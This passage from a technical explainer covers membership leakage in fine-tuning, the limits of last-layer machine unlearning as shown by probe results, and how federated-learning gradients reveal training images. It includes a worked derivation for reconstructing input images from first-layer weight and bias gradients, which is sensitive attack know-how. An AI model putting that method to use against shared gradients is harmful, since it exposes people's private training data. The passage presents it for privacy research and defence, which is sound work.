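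The methods that leaked least freeze all the model's weights and learn a few extra vectors, which act like additional words in front of the text or additional positions in each attention layer. Their AUC was 0.48 to 0.53 on Wikipedia text and news summaries. These methods also train very few parameters, so the result doesn't show that training near the input is safer in itself.

### Retraining the last layers to forget

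Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of some training records without training a new network from scratch. This would take much less computation if only the last layers had to change. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, tested this on a 110-layer ResNet by freezing the early layers and retraining the last ones without the deleted images. In one version, they reset the last layers first. In another, they continued training them without a reset, which was twice as fast and removed almost as much of the deleted images' influence.

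To detect what remained, they swapped the labels of 2,000 cats and 2,000 dogs in CIFAR-10 before training the original network, then asked the unlearning method to delete these 4,000 images. They did the same with 400 maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. The table, calculated from their counts for continued training, shows how often each network mistook one of the two classes for the other:

| Layers trained again | CIFAR-10, deleted images | CIFAR-10, new images | CIFAR-100, deleted images | CIFAR-100, new images |
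|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 46% | 99% | 35% |
| Last 10 | 31% | 17% | 81% | 29% |
| Last 50 | 14% | 11% | 22% | 18% |
| All 110, from scratch | 10% | 9% | 16% | 16% |

Half of all the cats and dogs had swapped labels, so the original network had little chance to learn the real difference between them. Its frozen layers may therefore lack useful features, which would cause mistakes on any cat or dog, including those in the new images. If mistakes are more common on the deleted images than on the new ones, that suggests the network still remembers those particular photographs.

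By this measure, changing the last ten layers left most of the memorisation in the CIFAR-100 network, where the gap between deleted and new images was still 52 percentage points. Changing the last 50 layers, nearly half the network, reduced the gap to about three points. The network trained from scratch had almost no gap on either dataset. How much the late layers matter therefore depends on how many layers count as late. The small gap after changing 50 layers also doesn't show that the first 60 stored nothing, because the new late layers might have stopped using information about the deleted images that remains in the early ones.

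A network can pass easier tests of forgetting when only its readout is changed. If it has to forget the whole class "cat", a new readout trained without cats will almost never answer "cat", whatever the earlier layers contain. *Layer Attack Unlearning* (2023) changes only the classification layer and reports better accuracy than methods that change the whole network. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) exposed the weakness of such tests by training a new readout to imitate the original network with the forgotten class masked. Judging by its output, the network seemed to have forgotten the class, although every earlier layer was identical to the original.

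### What probes find in networks that have forgotten

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made image networks forget whole classes, then fitted a linear probe to the last representation before the readout, using labels that included the forgotten classes. The table shows accuracy on images from the forgotten classes. "Random labels" means further training on those images with random labels. NegGrad+ raises the loss on those images while keeping it low on the others.

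| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten: output | Probe | CIFAR-100, 1 class forgotten: output | Probe | Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes forgotten: output | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 1.0% | 57.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 54.7% |
| New network trained without the classes | 0.0% | 77.4% | 0.0% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 30.4% |

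The first three rows suggest that unlearning mostly disconnects the readout from features that remain in the network. Gao and colleagues confirmed that changing only the readout gives similar results at the output. They propose fixing each class's readout weights to the average representation of that class. The readout then can't change unless the features do, and probes recover much less.

A high probe score does not prove that a trace of the forgotten class remains. In the last row, a probe recognised 77.4% of the forgotten class's images in a CIFAR-10 network that had never seen that class, because features learned from other classes also help to recognise it. On CIFAR-100, the probe scored higher on such a network than on the original. The most convincing evidence of a trace is from Tiny ImageNet, where the probe scored at least 24 points higher on the two unlearned networks than on the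 one that had never seen the class.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) encountered the same problem. It found that unlearned networks with 0% accuracy on forgotten classes could be fully restored, but retrained networks also recovered much of their accuracy because they started from pretrained weights that already contained useful features. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) addressed this by comparing the representations of unlearned networks with those of independently retrained ones. The unlearned networks differed from the retrained ones more than the retrained ones differed from each other, and these differences helped an attacker restore the deleted information faster. In language models, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) looked for leftover information by training a small decoder on each layer to generate the supposedly forgotten answers.

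Most of these tests concern whole classes or topics, but a person who wants their record deleted cares only about that record. A network may still recognise cats after losing every trace of one cat photograph. Goel and colleagues' comparison of deleted and new images comes closer to testing whether individual images have been forgotten.

### Recovering an image from first-layer gradients

Early layers can also reveal private data they have not memorised. In federated learning, the first-layer gradients that the parties share can contain the training images themselves.

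Suppose the first layer is dense, meaning that every unit takes all the pixels as input. Unit *i* computes a weighted sum of the pixels *xⱼ* plus a constant *bᵢ*, called its bias:

*zᵢ* = *wᵢ*₁*x*₁ + *wᵢ*₂*x*₂ + … + *bᵢ*

Let *dᵢ* be the rate at which the loss changes with *zᵢ*. As in the readout, a weight's gradient is this rate multiplied by the weight's input. The bias has no input, so its gradient is the rate itself. For a single training image, the gradients are therefore

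gradient of *wᵢⱼ* = *dᵢxⱼ*

gradient of *bᵢ* = *dᵢ*

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient, *dᵢ*, gives the pixel value *xⱼ*. If three pixels have the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and *dᵢ* is −0.4, the weight gradients are −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20. Dividing each of these by −0.4 recovers the pixel values. One unit is enough to recover the whole image, as long as its *dᵢ* is not zero. An attacker who sees the weights and biases before and after one ordinary training step can do the same without knowing the learning rate, because it cancels out in the division.

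When a batch contains several images, their gradients add up and the division usually returns a weighted mixture of the images. But if a rectified unit is active for only one image, *dᵢ* is zero for the others and the division returns that image intact. A convolutional first layer is harder to exploit this way because it uses the same weights at many positions, so its gradient mixes many patches of the image.

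Clipping in DP-SGD does not by itself stop an attacker from recovering a dense layer's input by dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient, because clipping multiplies both gradients by the same number. Adding noise does protect the input, because it changes the two gradients by different amounts. In a later dense layer, the division gives the activations entering that layer, which an attacker would still have to turn back into an image.

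This derivation does not depend on what the network has learned, so it works even on the first training step, when the weights are still random and no layer has memorised anything. Mo and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that first layers reveal more about the input and last layers more about whether an example was in the training data. Encrypting only the last layer, as Mazzone and colleagues did to block membership attacks, would leave the first layer's gradients exposed.
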